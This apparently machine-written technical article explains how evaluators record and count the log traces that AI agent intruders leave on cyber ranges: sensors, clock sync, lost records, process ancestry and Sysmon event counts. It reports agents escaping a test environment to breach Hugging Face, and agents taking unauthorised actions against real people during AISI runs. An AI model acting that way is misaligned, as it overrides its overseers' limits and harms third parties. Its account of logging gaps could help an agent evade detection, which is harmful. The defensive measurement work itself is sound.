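# Measuring the host and network traces left by AI intruders

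## What an intrusion leaves behind

A computer intrusion is the use of a machine or network by someone who has no permission to use it. Intrusions nearly always leave records, called logs, because computers record much of what they do for unrelated reasons, so that administrators can trace faults and auditors can see who used which account. NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), a draft from the US standards agency, defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets, including cloud services. An event is one entry in a log, such as a login or a program start. A host is any single computer on the network, and telemetry is the general name for the records that hosts, networks and services produce about their own activity.

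An intruder can now be an AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The model cannot access a network by itself, so software called a harness supplies its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what researchers know about AI intruders comes from deliberate tests on a cyber range, which is a simulated network for security testing.

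### A scan, a login, a program, a copied file

Suppose an agent controls one laptop in a company's office and is trying to get a document from a file server. It has an employee's stolen password but not the server's network address.

The intruder starts with a scan, trying 200 addresses on five ports each (a port is the number that directs a connection to one of a computer's services), for a total of 1,000 attempts in ten minutes. Scan breadth is the number of distinct addresses and ports that one source tries within a stated time. A firewall between the office and the servers refuses most of the attempts and logs each refusal. Routers along the way keep a coarser record called a flow, which summarises one network conversation by listing the two addresses, the ports, the protocol, the duration and the number of bytes.

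After finding the server, the agent logs in. The Windows server records a successful login in its own Security log under event number 4624, and a failed one under 4625. The domain controller, which checks passwords for the whole Windows network, records the check separately, so one action leaves events on two machines. A Linux server would record the login in a text file, which is /var/log/auth.log on Debian and Ubuntu and /var/log/secure on the Red Hat family, according to CyberDefenders' *Event Log*.

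The agent then runs a program that searches the disk, and finally it copies the document to a machine outside the company.

| Step | Typical record | Where it lies | What is missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | One entry per refused connection; flows | Firewall; routers | Which program on the laptop made the attempts |
| Login | Event 4624; a record of the password check | File server; domain controller | Whether the account's owner was the one logging in |
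| Program run | Event 4688, or event 1 of Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool for detailed logging | File server | In 4688, the full command, unless an administrator has turned that setting on |
| File copied out | A flow with its byte count; an entry for an allowed outbound connection | Border router; firewall | The name and content of the file |

All the Windows and network records in the table appear in *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, 2025 guidance from several government agencies on which records to collect centrally. For firewalls, it recommends collecting records of refused inbound connections but marks records of allowed ones as optional. This affects trace counts, because a company that skips the optional records may hold a thousand firewall entries for failed attempts and none for the connection that succeeded, though its routers' flow records should still cover that connection.

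Two kinds of software use these records while an intrusion is under way. Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) runs on each host, records its processes, files and connections, and raises an alert or blocks a program when the activity matches a suspicious pattern. A security information and event management system (SIEM) is a central log store that gathers records from many machines and applies alert rules to them. The analysts who read the alerts work in a security operations centre (SOC).

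The intruder's records are unlabeled and can resemble those of normal activity. The employee whose password the agent stole logs in every morning, and the backup system sends out far more data every night than the agent did. Evaluators therefore need a baseline, the telemetry that the same systems produce without the intruder. The footprint of an operation is the set of records that it adds to a stated set of logs and sensors. The logs and sensors must be stated because changing them changes the footprint. For example, turning off process logging on the file server shrinks the footprint even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

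In a test, evaluators also have an action log, which no victim of a real intrusion has. It is the harness's own record of every command the agent issued, and it serves as the answer key. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) includes transcripts of this kind, in which each entry has a timestamp to the millisecond and contains either the model's text and command or the machine's reply. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ran a command to list the running processes, and the list included both the shell that received the command and the program that the shell started, so one command produced two process starts. The harness dated that exchange 23:17, while the host dated the same processes 03:17, presumably because of time zones. An evaluator who matched the two records by clock time alone would search the wrong part of the host's log.

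### Four quantities behind the word "noisy"

Someone who calls an attack noisy may mean that the agent did a lot, that the sensors recorded a lot, that many alerts went off, or that an investigator could prove a lot afterwards. These quantities have different units (commands, events, alerts and proven actions). Any of them can be large while the next is close to nothing, so none is a fixed share of the one before.

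As an example with invented figures, suppose the agent logs in to the file server and runs 400 commands. Nobody has turned on process logging and the server has no EDR, so its logs hold only a handful of events, including the login.

The firewall writes close to 1,000 log entries for the scan and forwards them all to the SIEM. None of them raises an alert, because the company's own vulnerability scanner produces the same pattern every night and the security team long ago configured the SIEM to ignore it.

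An intrusion can also raise many alerts that prove little. Suppose the agent has no password and guesses for an hour, and the SIEM raises 300 alerts for failed logins before one guess succeeds. By the time analysts review the alerts two weeks later, the server has overwritten its older events, including the record of what followed the successful login. The investigator can prove that somebody guessed passwords, but not what they did with the account.

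Ordinary design decisions produce gaps like these. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* describes a two-stage process in which machines send their records to a collection point and the SIEM then takes in some of them. The agencies strongly discourage using the SIEM to store all logs. A record can therefore be available at the collection point for a later investigation even though no alert rule ever ran on it. The rules are also fallible. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, treat false alarms, missed attacks and delays as normal for alerts in a working SOC. Their design also includes help-desk tickets from users who cannot open their files. These tickets usually arrive later than the telemetry. Detection means that a defender, human or automatic, notices the intrusion while or after it happens,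 so a help-desk ticket can lead to detection without any alert.

Reconstruction means establishing from records what the intruder did, in what order and to which systems. An action is recoverable if the surviving logs hold enough records to prove that it happened. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* summarises an August 2026 document from CISA, the US cyber security agency, on why logs fail to provide this proof. A fully connected log source can still be useless in an incident because its data arrives late, lacks key details, carries unreliable timestamps or survives only as summaries. Recovery also depends on how long logs are kept. The US federal baseline is to keep them searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

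An intact record can also be misleading. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router on a British test network let an agent forge connections that appeared to start inside the network. A flow record of such a connection would match what crossed the wire but still list the wrong machine as the source.

Conversely, a single signal can lead investigators to many proven actions. On 28 July 2026 the security team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI reports that the investigation found 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI was running the agents itself, so its investigators presumably had the action logs, whereas the owner of an attacked system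 would have had only their own telemetry.

### Why evaluators count traces

Cyber evaluations usually measure a success rate. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted all the simulated personal data from a replica of the Equifax breach in two of five trials. AISI also counts the steps a model completes. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the model completed an average of 22 of 32 steps on a simulated corporate network and achieved a complete takeover in three of ten attempts.

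Neither result shows whether anyone would have noticed the intrusion. AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. The lack of a penalty also makes any footprint measured there harder to interpret, because an agent may act less stealthily than it would on a network where an alert ends the attempt.

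*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limits of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player hunts for a hidden string. AISI used these puzzles before it built its own ranges, and harder ranges have closed the gap only in part. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) presents the institute's most difficult network so far, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Zorz notes that the range ran automated endpoint protection but had no SOC, and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, and its perfect score doesn't show whether a shift of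 analysts would have caught an agent at work for that long. Since both models scored 100%, the success rate no longer separates them, but time and cost still do, and a footprint might.

Some evidence suggests that breaking in and going unnoticed are different abilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attack simulation and 52% on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%, so evasion barely improved while attack success rose by six points. The attack and evasion scores come from separate categories of challenge, though, so they don't measure the same attack.

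The obvious remedy is to put defenders on the range. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) think useful assessments now probably need them. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. Some researchers have used AI agents as defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes scenarios that ran first without a defender agent and then with one. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), the defender starts work 30 minutes before the attacker, and the measure of stealth is the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first detection, together with what triggered that detection.

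Time to detection depends on both the attacker and the defender, so replacing the defender changes it even if the attacker repeats every command. A footprint can be measured without a defender. Evaluators can collect the records on an undefended range and later run different alert rules over them or give them to different analysts. They do need access to the machines, which not every range allows. Some of the labs in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* didn't let evaluators see into the hosts, so host events can't be counted there.

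StealthBench uses a simpler method. Dawson and Wood ran eight models through 14 small tasks, five times each, under a prompt that neither encouraged nor discouraged stealth. Three language models then read the full transcript of each run and voted on whether the agent had been careless. No model both solved the task and passed the vote in more than 54% of its valid runs. That figure mixes skill with discretion, since a careful agent that fails the task lowers it as much as a reckless one that succeeds. More importantly, the judges estimated from the transcript how visible the agent was, and nobody counted what the target's sensors had recorded.

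A count of those records is useful only if it reflects something a defender cares about, and the thousand ignored firewall entries show that it may not. Footprint measurement should therefore establish which counts predict that defenders will notice an intrusion, and how much of the operation an investigator could reconstruct from the records. CISA's logging document likewise treats near-real-time monitoring and reconstruction after a compromise as separate goals. The same log can serve one goal well and the other badly. An alert rule needs a record within minutes but may need only a few of its fields, while an investigator can wait a day for an archive to load but needs the original entry, with its details and correct time.

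## Recording a test run and isolating the agent's traces

A footprint count depends on which records the range keeps and which of them evaluators assign to the agent. Evaluators have to make many of these choices before the agent starts, because they can't recover an event that no sensor recorded. A workable order is to choose the sensors, fix and publish their configuration, synchronise the clocks, record idle runs, snapshot the hosts, run the agent, check the collectors for lost records, and then match the remaining records to the action log.

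### Sensors and their settings

On Windows the common choice is Sysmon, which now ships as part of Windows, according to the log-software vendor NXLog. Linux offers more options. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of capturing activity in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files, start processes or make connections. Tracing programs from outside the kernel is slow and misses network packets. Linux's built-in audit system, auditd, is inefficient when events arrive quickly for long periods. The researchers prefer eBPF, which loads small, safety-checked programs into the kernel. In their tests, the eBPF programs with the least overhead added about 1% to the CPU time of network and process work and 7% to that of file work.

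A sensor's position affects its count. One that fires when a request enters the kernel also records requests that the kernel then refuses. Evaluators can reasonably measure a footprint in attempts or in completed actions, because a refused attempt can also alert a defender, but they can't add attempts on one host to completed actions on another. Some eBPF programs can also attach to a single container (an isolated environment that shares its host's kernel with other containers), which keeps other containers' events out of the log. But if an agent escapes from the container, the sensor no longer records what it does.

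Settings matter as much as the choice of tool. Sysmon applies its include and exclude rules before events reach the log, so excluded events can't be searched later. Raesa, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics*, from their testing of Velociraptor, an open-source investigation tool. They used a standard attack test to plant a WMI subscription, a Windows feature that starts a program when some condition is met. Sysmon recorded no WMI events on its default settings, because an administrator has to turn those event types on. An evaluator who measured the footprint by counting WMI events would have reported zero, even though the attack worked.

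Kernel sensors have the opposite problem. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used Tracee, an eBPF sensor, to record small scripted attacks, each demonstrating one technique. The average attack came with more than 62,000 raw lines. Most evaluators will want to condense output like that, and condensing can change which run looks louder. AuditBench, the benchmark that Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, provides its lab logs both raw and in a compact form that links each process to the objects it acted on. One five-minute scenario shrinks from 1,229,728 lines to 5,198. Two others swap places:

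| AuditBench alert-triage scenario | Duration | Raw lines | Lines after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 4 | 600 seconds | 10,980 | 2,618 |
| Scenario 5 | 360 seconds | 369,109 | 2,064 |

Scenario 5 produced about 34 times as many raw lines as scenario 4, but somewhat fewer after processing. A published count therefore needs to come with the processing rules and the sensor's version and configuration. Anand and colleagues released their log-capturing configurations with the data. Sysmon makes part of this easy, since one command prints the current configuration and event 16 records every change to it, with a hash (a short fingerprint) of any configuration file used, according to the community guide *sysmon events*. If a second event 16 appears during a run, the counts before and after it aren't comparable.

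### What a real organisation would have kept

Raesa and colleagues also measured how much Sysmon writes. One Windows test machine logged 1,427 records in 24 hours, about one a minute, totaling 2,166,784 bytes. At that rate, 10,000 machines would produce about 21.67 GB a day for a company to send and store centrally.

That multiplication treats 10,000 employees' computers as copies of one lab machine. The researchers call the resulting 21.67 GB figure conservative, and their second experiment suggests it could be far too low. In that experiment, the Sysmon log reached about 108 MB during testing, which they convert to between 2.5 and 3 GB a day for a single machine. This is more than a thousand times the first rate, and 10,000 such machines would write 25 to 30 TB a day. The 21.67 GB figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as typical.

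Both figures still imply that a footprint measured on a range with every sensor switched on is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical victim would have recorded. Central storage costs money and most of the volume is routine, so companies have good reason to filter it. The Velociraptor study recommends running detection rules on each machine and forwarding only the matches, and the government guidance on SIEMs also advises against storing everything in them. Evaluators can keep the full set of records and count twice, once over everything and once over the records that a stated kind of organisation would have collected.

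### Before the agent starts

Matching records across machines requires clocks that agree or have a known error. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors use time, states that if host A's clock can be wrong by up to *a* and host B's by up to *b*, timestamps alone prove the order of two events only when they differ by more than *a* + *b*. With errors of up to 50 milliseconds on each host, the timestamps must differ by more than 100 milliseconds. The review cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Clocks on a test range should be far more accurate, but evaluators should still measure the offset. They can run a harmless command containing a unique string on every host at the start and end of a run, then compare its time in the harness's record with its time in the host's log. This check would have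 immediately exposed the four-hour gap in Anthropic's transcript.

Heinzl and Nissl also separate the time of an event, as logged by the sensor, from the time its record reached the collector. Matching should use the event time. The arrival time helps in deciding how long to wait for late records before closing the dataset.

The idle runs come next and supply the baseline. The agent does nothing during these runs, but the simulated employees, scheduled jobs and backups should carry on as they will during the attack, at the same time of day and for the same duration, with the harness connected. LMDG (Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues, 2025), a framework for generating attack datasets, has scripted employees who log in, take lunch breaks, browse and open programs on a partly random schedule. Its network of 25 virtual machines ran for 13 days before the first attack. A baseline recorded on somebody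 else's machines can't replace the idle runs, given the thousandfold spread in the Velociraptor study.

The last preparation is to take a snapshot of each host's files, settings and accounts. Hosts should also return to the same starting state before every run, as they do in CAGE, the test software behind Liu, Dai and colleagues' *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (2026). Otherwise, an account that the agent created in the first run would be part of the starting state for the second.

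### Recording the agent's side

The harness's action log needs to record more than commands. In *Cyber-Agent-Flow*, Acosta, Nazim and colleagues built a framework that stores prompts, model responses, tool calls, command outputs, timing and a human analyst's notes. They demonstrated it on one penetration test, lasting about 50 minutes, in which the agent had to break into a web server and use it to reach an internal server. The log showed the agent repeating identical scans and typing commands meant for one console into another.

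Repeated scans add network records without adding progress, while a command that fails in the wrong console may appear in the action log but leave nothing on the target. Cyber-Agent-Flow records only the agent's side, so it can't show what traces either one left. Its timings for each phase are also less reliable than they look, because a language model estimated them from the log. Anyone using such a log as an answer key should calculate times from the timestamps.

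An action log is also incomplete by design. If the agent writes and runs a helper script, the log contains one command, whatever the script does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them. The paper's system runs the agent inside a small virtual machine and records the system calls (requests to the kernel) and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. Monitoring did not significantly slow the agents. In an intrusion test, this covers only the machine the agent works from, so the targets still need their own sensors.

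AgentSpy starts monitoring after the last preparation step and stops before the first collection step, so installing software and copying out results don't inflate the count. If the agent crashes or runs out of time, AgentSpy still collects the traces the agent left. An intrusion test needs to add a waiting period before monitoring stops, because an agent may have scheduled a program to run after its last command.

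### Checking the collectors for lost records

Collectors lose records, often without anyone noticing. *Ellipsis* (2022) measured Linux's audit system while a drone's flight-control program ran, and it dropped records at every tested rate above 100 cycles a second because its 50,000-entry buffer overflowed. Houssel and colleagues measured losses by generating a known number of events, for example 50,000 process starts, and computing

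loss = (1 − events recorded ÷ events expected) × 100%.

SPADE, a research system built on auditd, lost between 91% and 99% of events. eAudit, which uses eBPF and writes a raw stream of events without assembling them into a graph, lost none. These were stress tests, and the same tools might lose nothing when an agent types only a few hundred commands. But a fast scan or a recursive file search can produce a burst of events, and the tools then lose the most from the noisiest agents, which makes those agents look more like the quiet ones. The known-count test is worth running at the highest rate the agent could plausibly reach.

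Sysmon reports some of its own failures. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*, event 255 marks internal errors such as exhausted resources, and event 4 records the service starting or stopping. An event 255 can list how many records of each type the driver dropped. Evaluators should search for both events before counting any others.

The best published example of such checks comes from a study of AI agents that run on a user's own computer. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, recorded each run through five separate Linux sources: two file-notification services (inotify and fanotify), auditd, eBPF and a capture by the monitoring tool Sysdig. They admitted a run to the dataset only if it met these conditions:

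- The health checks on the sources passed, and no collector reported an invalid status.
- At least 0.95 of the file references resolved to a path. The kernel often refers to an open file by a number, and a record with an unresolved number doesn't show which file the agent touched.
- The software that merges the sources had excluded no write to the files under study.

All 236 runs without an attack had data from all five sources, no recorded drops and a path resolution of 1.0. The researchers also tested the sensors separately, with four file operations on each of four kinds of file, and found all 16 combinations in the merged record. Two smaller decisions are worth copying. They kept inotify out of the merged record so that it could serve as an independent check, and when an analysis tool failed on a run, they marked the data as insufficient rather than recording that nothing was found.

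"No recorded drops" is reliable only if the collectors detect their own losses. Heinzl and Nissl note that even trusted components can lose records through capacity limits or races during capture. A known-count test during the run would detect some of these losses. The study also monitored only single hosts. For an intrusion across a network, the checks would have to pass on every machine.

### Deciding which records belong to the agent

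The most direct way to isolate the agent's traces is to follow process ancestry. Nearly every process has a parent that started it, so evaluators can begin with the process the harness controls and collect all its descendants. According to Detection Wiki's *Microsoft-Windows-Sysmon*, Sysmon's process-start event records identifiers for the process, its parent and the login session. Microsoft describes one of these, the ProcessGUID, as unique across a Windows domain, which makes it safer to use than the process ID, which Windows reuses.

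LMDG automates the method. For each attack step, it takes the process number of the attacking software, finds the descendant processes that started within the step's time window, and labels every Windows event in that window that carries one of these process numbers. It then labels network connections using event 5156, which includes the responsible process. An earlier tool, LADEMU, ended the window when the attack software reported that it had finished. Mabrouk and colleagues criticise this because it can miss delayed activity, and they extended their window.

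Process ancestry misses activity when the agent gets another program to do the work. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) measures the shortfall in OpTC, a large public dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The dataset records a team of human attackers moving through a simulated company. Earlier researchers had labelled every flow leaving a compromised host as malicious, which gives about 25,000 flows, including all the legitimate traffic. Following process ancestry gives 563, and inspecting the logs by hand from that starting point raised the count to 1,359. The gap was proportionally larger for movement between hosts, where inspection raised the count from 15 to 249. Some of the missing flows came from hosts without system logs, so only the destination had recorded them and there was no process to trace. Others came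 from a built-in Windows service that carried out the attackers' remote commands but had not been started by their processes.

Session identifiers can link some of the agent's processes even when the chain of parent processes is broken. When an agent logs in with a stolen password, Windows gives the session a number that every process in it carries. The number doesn't help when a system service acts under its own account, and if the real employee is using the same session, it also matches the employee's processes.

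Evaluators can compare snapshots of the host's state from before and after the run and list what changed, without tracing process ancestry. The list includes changes by everyone else on the machine, so snapshots work best on a host with no other users. They also miss anything that existed only between them, such as a file that the agent created and deleted, and a snapshot of files contains no network connections. Windows keeps some histories that fill in part of what snapshots miss, including a journal of file changes and Prefetch files that show which programs ran. Evaluators should copy both as soon as the run ends because they are short-lived. Raesa and colleagues give the journal's default size as 32 MB, after which new entries overwrite old ones, and Prefetch keeps only the last eight run times of each program.

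Subtracting the baseline needs neither process identifiers nor a quiet host. Suppose ten idle hours average 1,200 events with a standard deviation of 150, and the attack hour has 1,650. The excess is 1,650 − 1,200 = 450 events. Its standard error has two parts, because the attack hour contains its own background, which varies by 150 like any other hour, and the average of ten idle hours is itself uncertain by 150/√10, or about 47:

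standard error = √(150² + 150²/10) = 150 × √1.1 ≈ 157.

Using only the standard error of 47 is a common mistake that makes the result look more than three times as precise as it is. With ten idle runs, the 95% interval is roughly 450 ± 356 events, or 94 to 806. The agent very probably added something, but the count is nearly useless for ranking it against another agent that added 300. Recording 100 idle hours instead of ten would only reduce the standard error to 151. Repeating the attack helps far more, since averaging ten attack hours would reduce it to about 67 if the agent added the same number of events each time.

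Subtraction is therefore weakest for agents that produce few events. Malicious events made up less than 1% of all activity in the LMDG dataset, and 1% of the example's baseline is 12 events, far too few for this method to detect. The method also depends on the agent not changing the background activity. If the agent locks an employee out of an account, the employee's normal events disappear and the measured excess is too small.

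These weaknesses differ enough that the methods can check one another. Suppose ancestry assigns 200 events to the agent in the same hour. The other 250 may come from system services or from an unusually busy hour, and the total, at 1.6 standard errors, is too uncertain to show which. Subtracting each event type separately might show it, because the background count varies little for a type that almost never occurs in idle hours.

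The final step is to match the assigned records to the action log in both directions. A command without a record may have failed, or it may have run where no sensor was recording, and the command's output often shows which. A record without a command may come from a helper script, a delayed task or a benign program. The harness's own connection to the target also leaves records. LMDG removes this control traffic for realism, but a real intruder needs some channel too. Evaluators who remove the traffic should therefore report how many records they removed.

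Some records will remain unresolved, and they belong in a separate category. Even well-studied labels have gaps. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) compared the most comprehensive published labels for another set of DARPA attack exercises with the official reports and found that the labels omitted several documented attacks. It added 21 malicious items, such as processes and files, that anyone using the old labels would have counted as background.

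## Measuring traces on the host: processes, files and registry

After evaluators have assigned records to the agent, they have to choose which to count. On Windows, most candidates are Sysmon events. Sysmon defines 30 event types, which *Sysmon event IDs* (Audzeyeu, 2026) ranks by how widely a company should collect them. The guide recommends collecting process starts, registry changes and DNS queries on every machine; network connections and file creations only with filters; and file deletions only for particular needs. A count based on file deletions would therefore depend on records that many victims wouldn't have.

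### What each record type shows

Sysmon's event 1 records a new process. An agent produces one when its command starts a program, and often another for the shell that the harness opens to run the command. The most useful fields are the command line, the parent process, the user and a hash of the program file. Windows' own event 4688 has no hash or parent command line. Perez (2026) points out in *Building a Detection Foundation* that the hash still identifies a legitimate tool after someone renames it. Event 1 doesn't record what happens inside a running process. Listing a folder in PowerShell, Windows' scripting shell, starts no new program, and a Python script can work for hours and produce only one event 1. Windows can log PowerShell scripts separately, and Perez recommends collecting that log alongside Sysmon's.

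Sysmon's Event 3 links a network connection to the process that made it. Logins to other machines, downloads and uploads can all produce it. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024), Microsoft's reference page for the tool, lists the event as off by default, so a standard installation records none of the agent's connections. The process identifier, destination address and port matter most. The destination's host name is less reliable because, according to *sysmon events*, it is often empty or belongs to a content delivery network. The event has no byte count, so a one-kilobyte request and a ten-gigabyte upload look the same.

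Sysmon's Event 11 records the path of each file that a process creates or overwrites, along with the process responsible. Agents trigger it when they write helper scripts, download tools or gather documents in a working folder. Sysmon has no event for ordinary file reads, so an agent that reads documents without copying them leaves no file events. Sysmon also logs no Event 11 when antivirus software blocks the file first, although the antivirus software should have its own record of the block.

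The registry is Windows' database of settings. Sysmon records event 12 when an entry is created or deleted, event 13 when its value changes, and event 14 when it is renamed. An agent causes these events when it installs a service, changes a security setting or makes a program start at login. The main fields are the process and the entry's full path, which Sysmon calls TargetObject. The sources disagree about whether event 13 includes the new value. *sysmon events*, which draws on an older guide, says it never does, but Microsoft's page by Russinovich and Garnier, the better authority, says it does for two numeric types. Sysmon doesn't log the previous value, so evaluators need the snapshot from before the run to see what the agent replaced.

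Event 22 records a DNS query, in which a program looks up the address behind a name such as example.com. Agents make these queries when they install packages or upload to a named server, but not when they connect directly to a numeric address. The fields to keep are the queried name and the process. Sysmon also logs queries that Windows answers from its own cache, so a host's log can show more queries than the DNS server received. Perez disagrees with Audzeyeu about collecting this event everywhere, because employees' computers make so many queries that useful ones are hard to find, but he considers it very valuable on servers.

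Events 23 and 26 both record a deleted file. Event 23 also saves a copy of it. These copies can fill the disk, but they may be worth the space on a test range. If the agent writes a helper script, runs it and deletes it, the copy shows the script's contents even if the action log has only the command that ran it. Unless evaluators exclude the folder of saved copies from their before-and-after snapshots, they will count the sensor's files as the agent's.

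Linux has rough equivalents for most of these events:

| Activity | auditd | eBPF |
|---|---|---|
| Program start | The `execve` system call, with its arguments | The same call, or the kernel's own process-start signal |
| Network connection | The `connect` call | The kernel's connection functions |
| File creation | A file-opening call with the "create" option, or a watch on a folder | The kernel's file functions |
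| Registry change | No equivalent; watches on configuration files come closest | The same, through the file functions |
| DNS query | No dedicated record; at best, traffic to port 53 | Packets to port 53, or the library function that looks up names |
| File deletion | The `unlink` and `unlinkat` calls | The kernel's deletion functions |

auditd usually writes several lines for one system call, such as one for the call, one for the arguments and one for each path. All of them share a serial number. Evaluators should count serial numbers, because counting lines would make a Linux host look several times louder than a Windows host on which the same thing happened.

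### From events to counts

These records support at least five kinds of count:

- **Raw events** are all the records assigned to the agent. They are useful for estimating storage and for comparing runs under one fixed configuration. One command that copies a folder can add hundreds.
- **Distinct programs and command lines** leave out repetition, so they measure how varied the agent's activity was. Random file names can make the same command look new each time, so evaluators should replace them with a placeholder before counting.
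- **Process-tree size and depth** describe the processes that descend from the agent's session on the host. Size is their number, and depth is the longest chain from parent to child. An agent whose scripts start other programs tends to have a deeper tree than one that types simple commands.
- **New files and keys** are the paths that the agent created or changed and that never appeared in the baseline. This count removes routine activity, but it shrinks as the baseline gets longer, so a published figure should include the baseline's duration.
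- **Remaining changes** are the differences between the snapshots from before and after the run. They show how much there is to clean up, and what an investigator who arrives late could still find on the disk.

The total number of events is a poor measure of how suspicious activity is. Ispahany, Islam and colleagues (2025) ran 50 ransomware attacks on Windows 11 virtual machines, for up to five minutes each, and collected 20,710 Sysmon events, or about 414 per attack. Their comparison data contained 176,130 events from harmless software, including games and utilities. A classifier using only five fields, including the registry path, the parent program and the process's privilege level, separated the two groups well. It scored 94.04% on a measure that accounts for the groups' unequal sizes, slightly higher than a classifier using 25 fields.

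Some of that success may come from the mix of event types, since only registry events have a registry path. The harmless programs also didn't represent normal office activity. The counts could be hard to reproduce too, because the researchers say they used Sysmon's default events, but their list includes network connections, which are off by default.

### A ten-command run, counted two ways

In this invented run, Agent A has to find a contract on a Windows file server and copy it to an outside machine. Its harness has a remote session open on the server and starts a new shell for every command.

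| Command | Process starts | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show the current account | 2 | None |
| 2. Show network settings | 2 | None |
| 3. List running processes | 2 | None |
| 4. List shared folders | 3 | None |
| 5. Search the first folder | 2 | None |
| 6. Search the second folder | 2 | None |
| 7. Search the second folder again | 2 | None |
| 8. Compress the contract | 2 | 1 file created |
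| 9. Upload the compressed file | 2 | 1 DNS query, 1 connection |
| 10. Delete the compressed file | 1 | 1 file deleted |

Most commands start a shell and one program. In command 4, that program also starts a helper, which makes the process tree three levels deep. Deleting a file needs only the shell. In total, the commands start 20 processes. Command 7 repeats command 6 exactly, so only 18 command lines are distinct. They come from nine programs: the shell, the helper and seven tools.

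Agent B has the same task and also uses ten commands, but only two of them start a process. It opens one PowerShell process and does nearly everything inside it. It looks up the account and the shared folders, then writes and runs a search script that copies 40 possible documents into a working folder. It reads the copies, compresses the right one with a separate program, uploads the result and deletes the copies. Finally, it changes a registry value so that the script runs again at the next login.

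Suppose the server has a sparse Sysmon configuration that records all process starts and DNS queries, connections to a few ports (including the upload port), new files with program or script extensions, and registry changes that make programs start automatically. The detailed configuration records every event of the types above, using event 26 for deletions. The count excludes both agents' activity outside these event types.

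| Count | A, sparse | B, sparse | A, detailed | B, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw events | 22 | 6 | 24 | 87 |
| Distinct programs | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Distinct command lines | 18 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Tree size and depth | 20, 3 | 2, 2 | 20, 3 | 2, 2 |
| New files and keys | 0 | 2 | 1 | 43 |
| Remaining changes (from snapshots) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The sparse configuration records almost four times as many events for agent A as for agent B. Each agent's actions are the same under both configurations, but the detailed one records more than three times as many events for agent B as for agent A. It adds two events for agent A, the creation and deletion of the compressed file, and 81 for agent B: the 40 copies, their 40 deletions and the compressed file.

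The choice of count can also reverse the ranking within one configuration. On the sparse server, agent A has more raw events and a higher total on every process count, but the log shows no new files or keys from it, whereas it does show agent B's script and registry value. The snapshots also show agent B's compressed file, which the sparse log omits. Agent A therefore ranks higher on visible command activity, and agent B on changes to the server.

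Perez's published configuration excludes every process started by svchost.exe, the program that runs many Windows services. Perez presents the configuration as a starting point to tune, and evaluators who copied it unchanged would lose some of the service-run activity that process ancestry also misses.

### What remains without Sysmon

Many victims will have no Sysmon log. The version built into Windows is off by default, according to Microsoft's Windows 11 update notes. Evaluators can still find persistent traces, which stay on the host after the run ends. Passing traces, such as memory contents or open connections, disappear unless a sensor logs them or someone copies them in time.

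Prefetch files are a persistent trace of program starts. Each file holds the program's last eight run times and a count of all its runs. Agent A started its shell ten times, so the shell's Prefetch file would lack the times of the first two starts, but its run counter would have risen by ten. Velociraptor's *Evidence Of Execution* explains that Windows updates the Prefetch file at every run, so the file system's change journal may still hold the missing times. Prefetch doesn't record who ran the program or with what arguments.

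Prefetch files have no fixed lifetime. According to *Windows forensic keys*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), Windows 8 and later keep up to 1,024 of them, while older versions kept 128. INCIBE adds that some versions of Windows Server have Prefetch off by default. On a file server like the one in the example, Prefetch might therefore have no record of the programs agent A started.

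Other Windows features cover some of the gaps, though each records something slightly different:

- The Background Activity Moderator, a Windows 10 service, records program runs under the account that started them.
- Amcache tracks a program's first run on the machine, including a run from an external drive.
- Shimcache lists programs with the time when their files last changed. That time can be earlier than the installation of Windows, so investigators shouldn't treat it as the time of a run.
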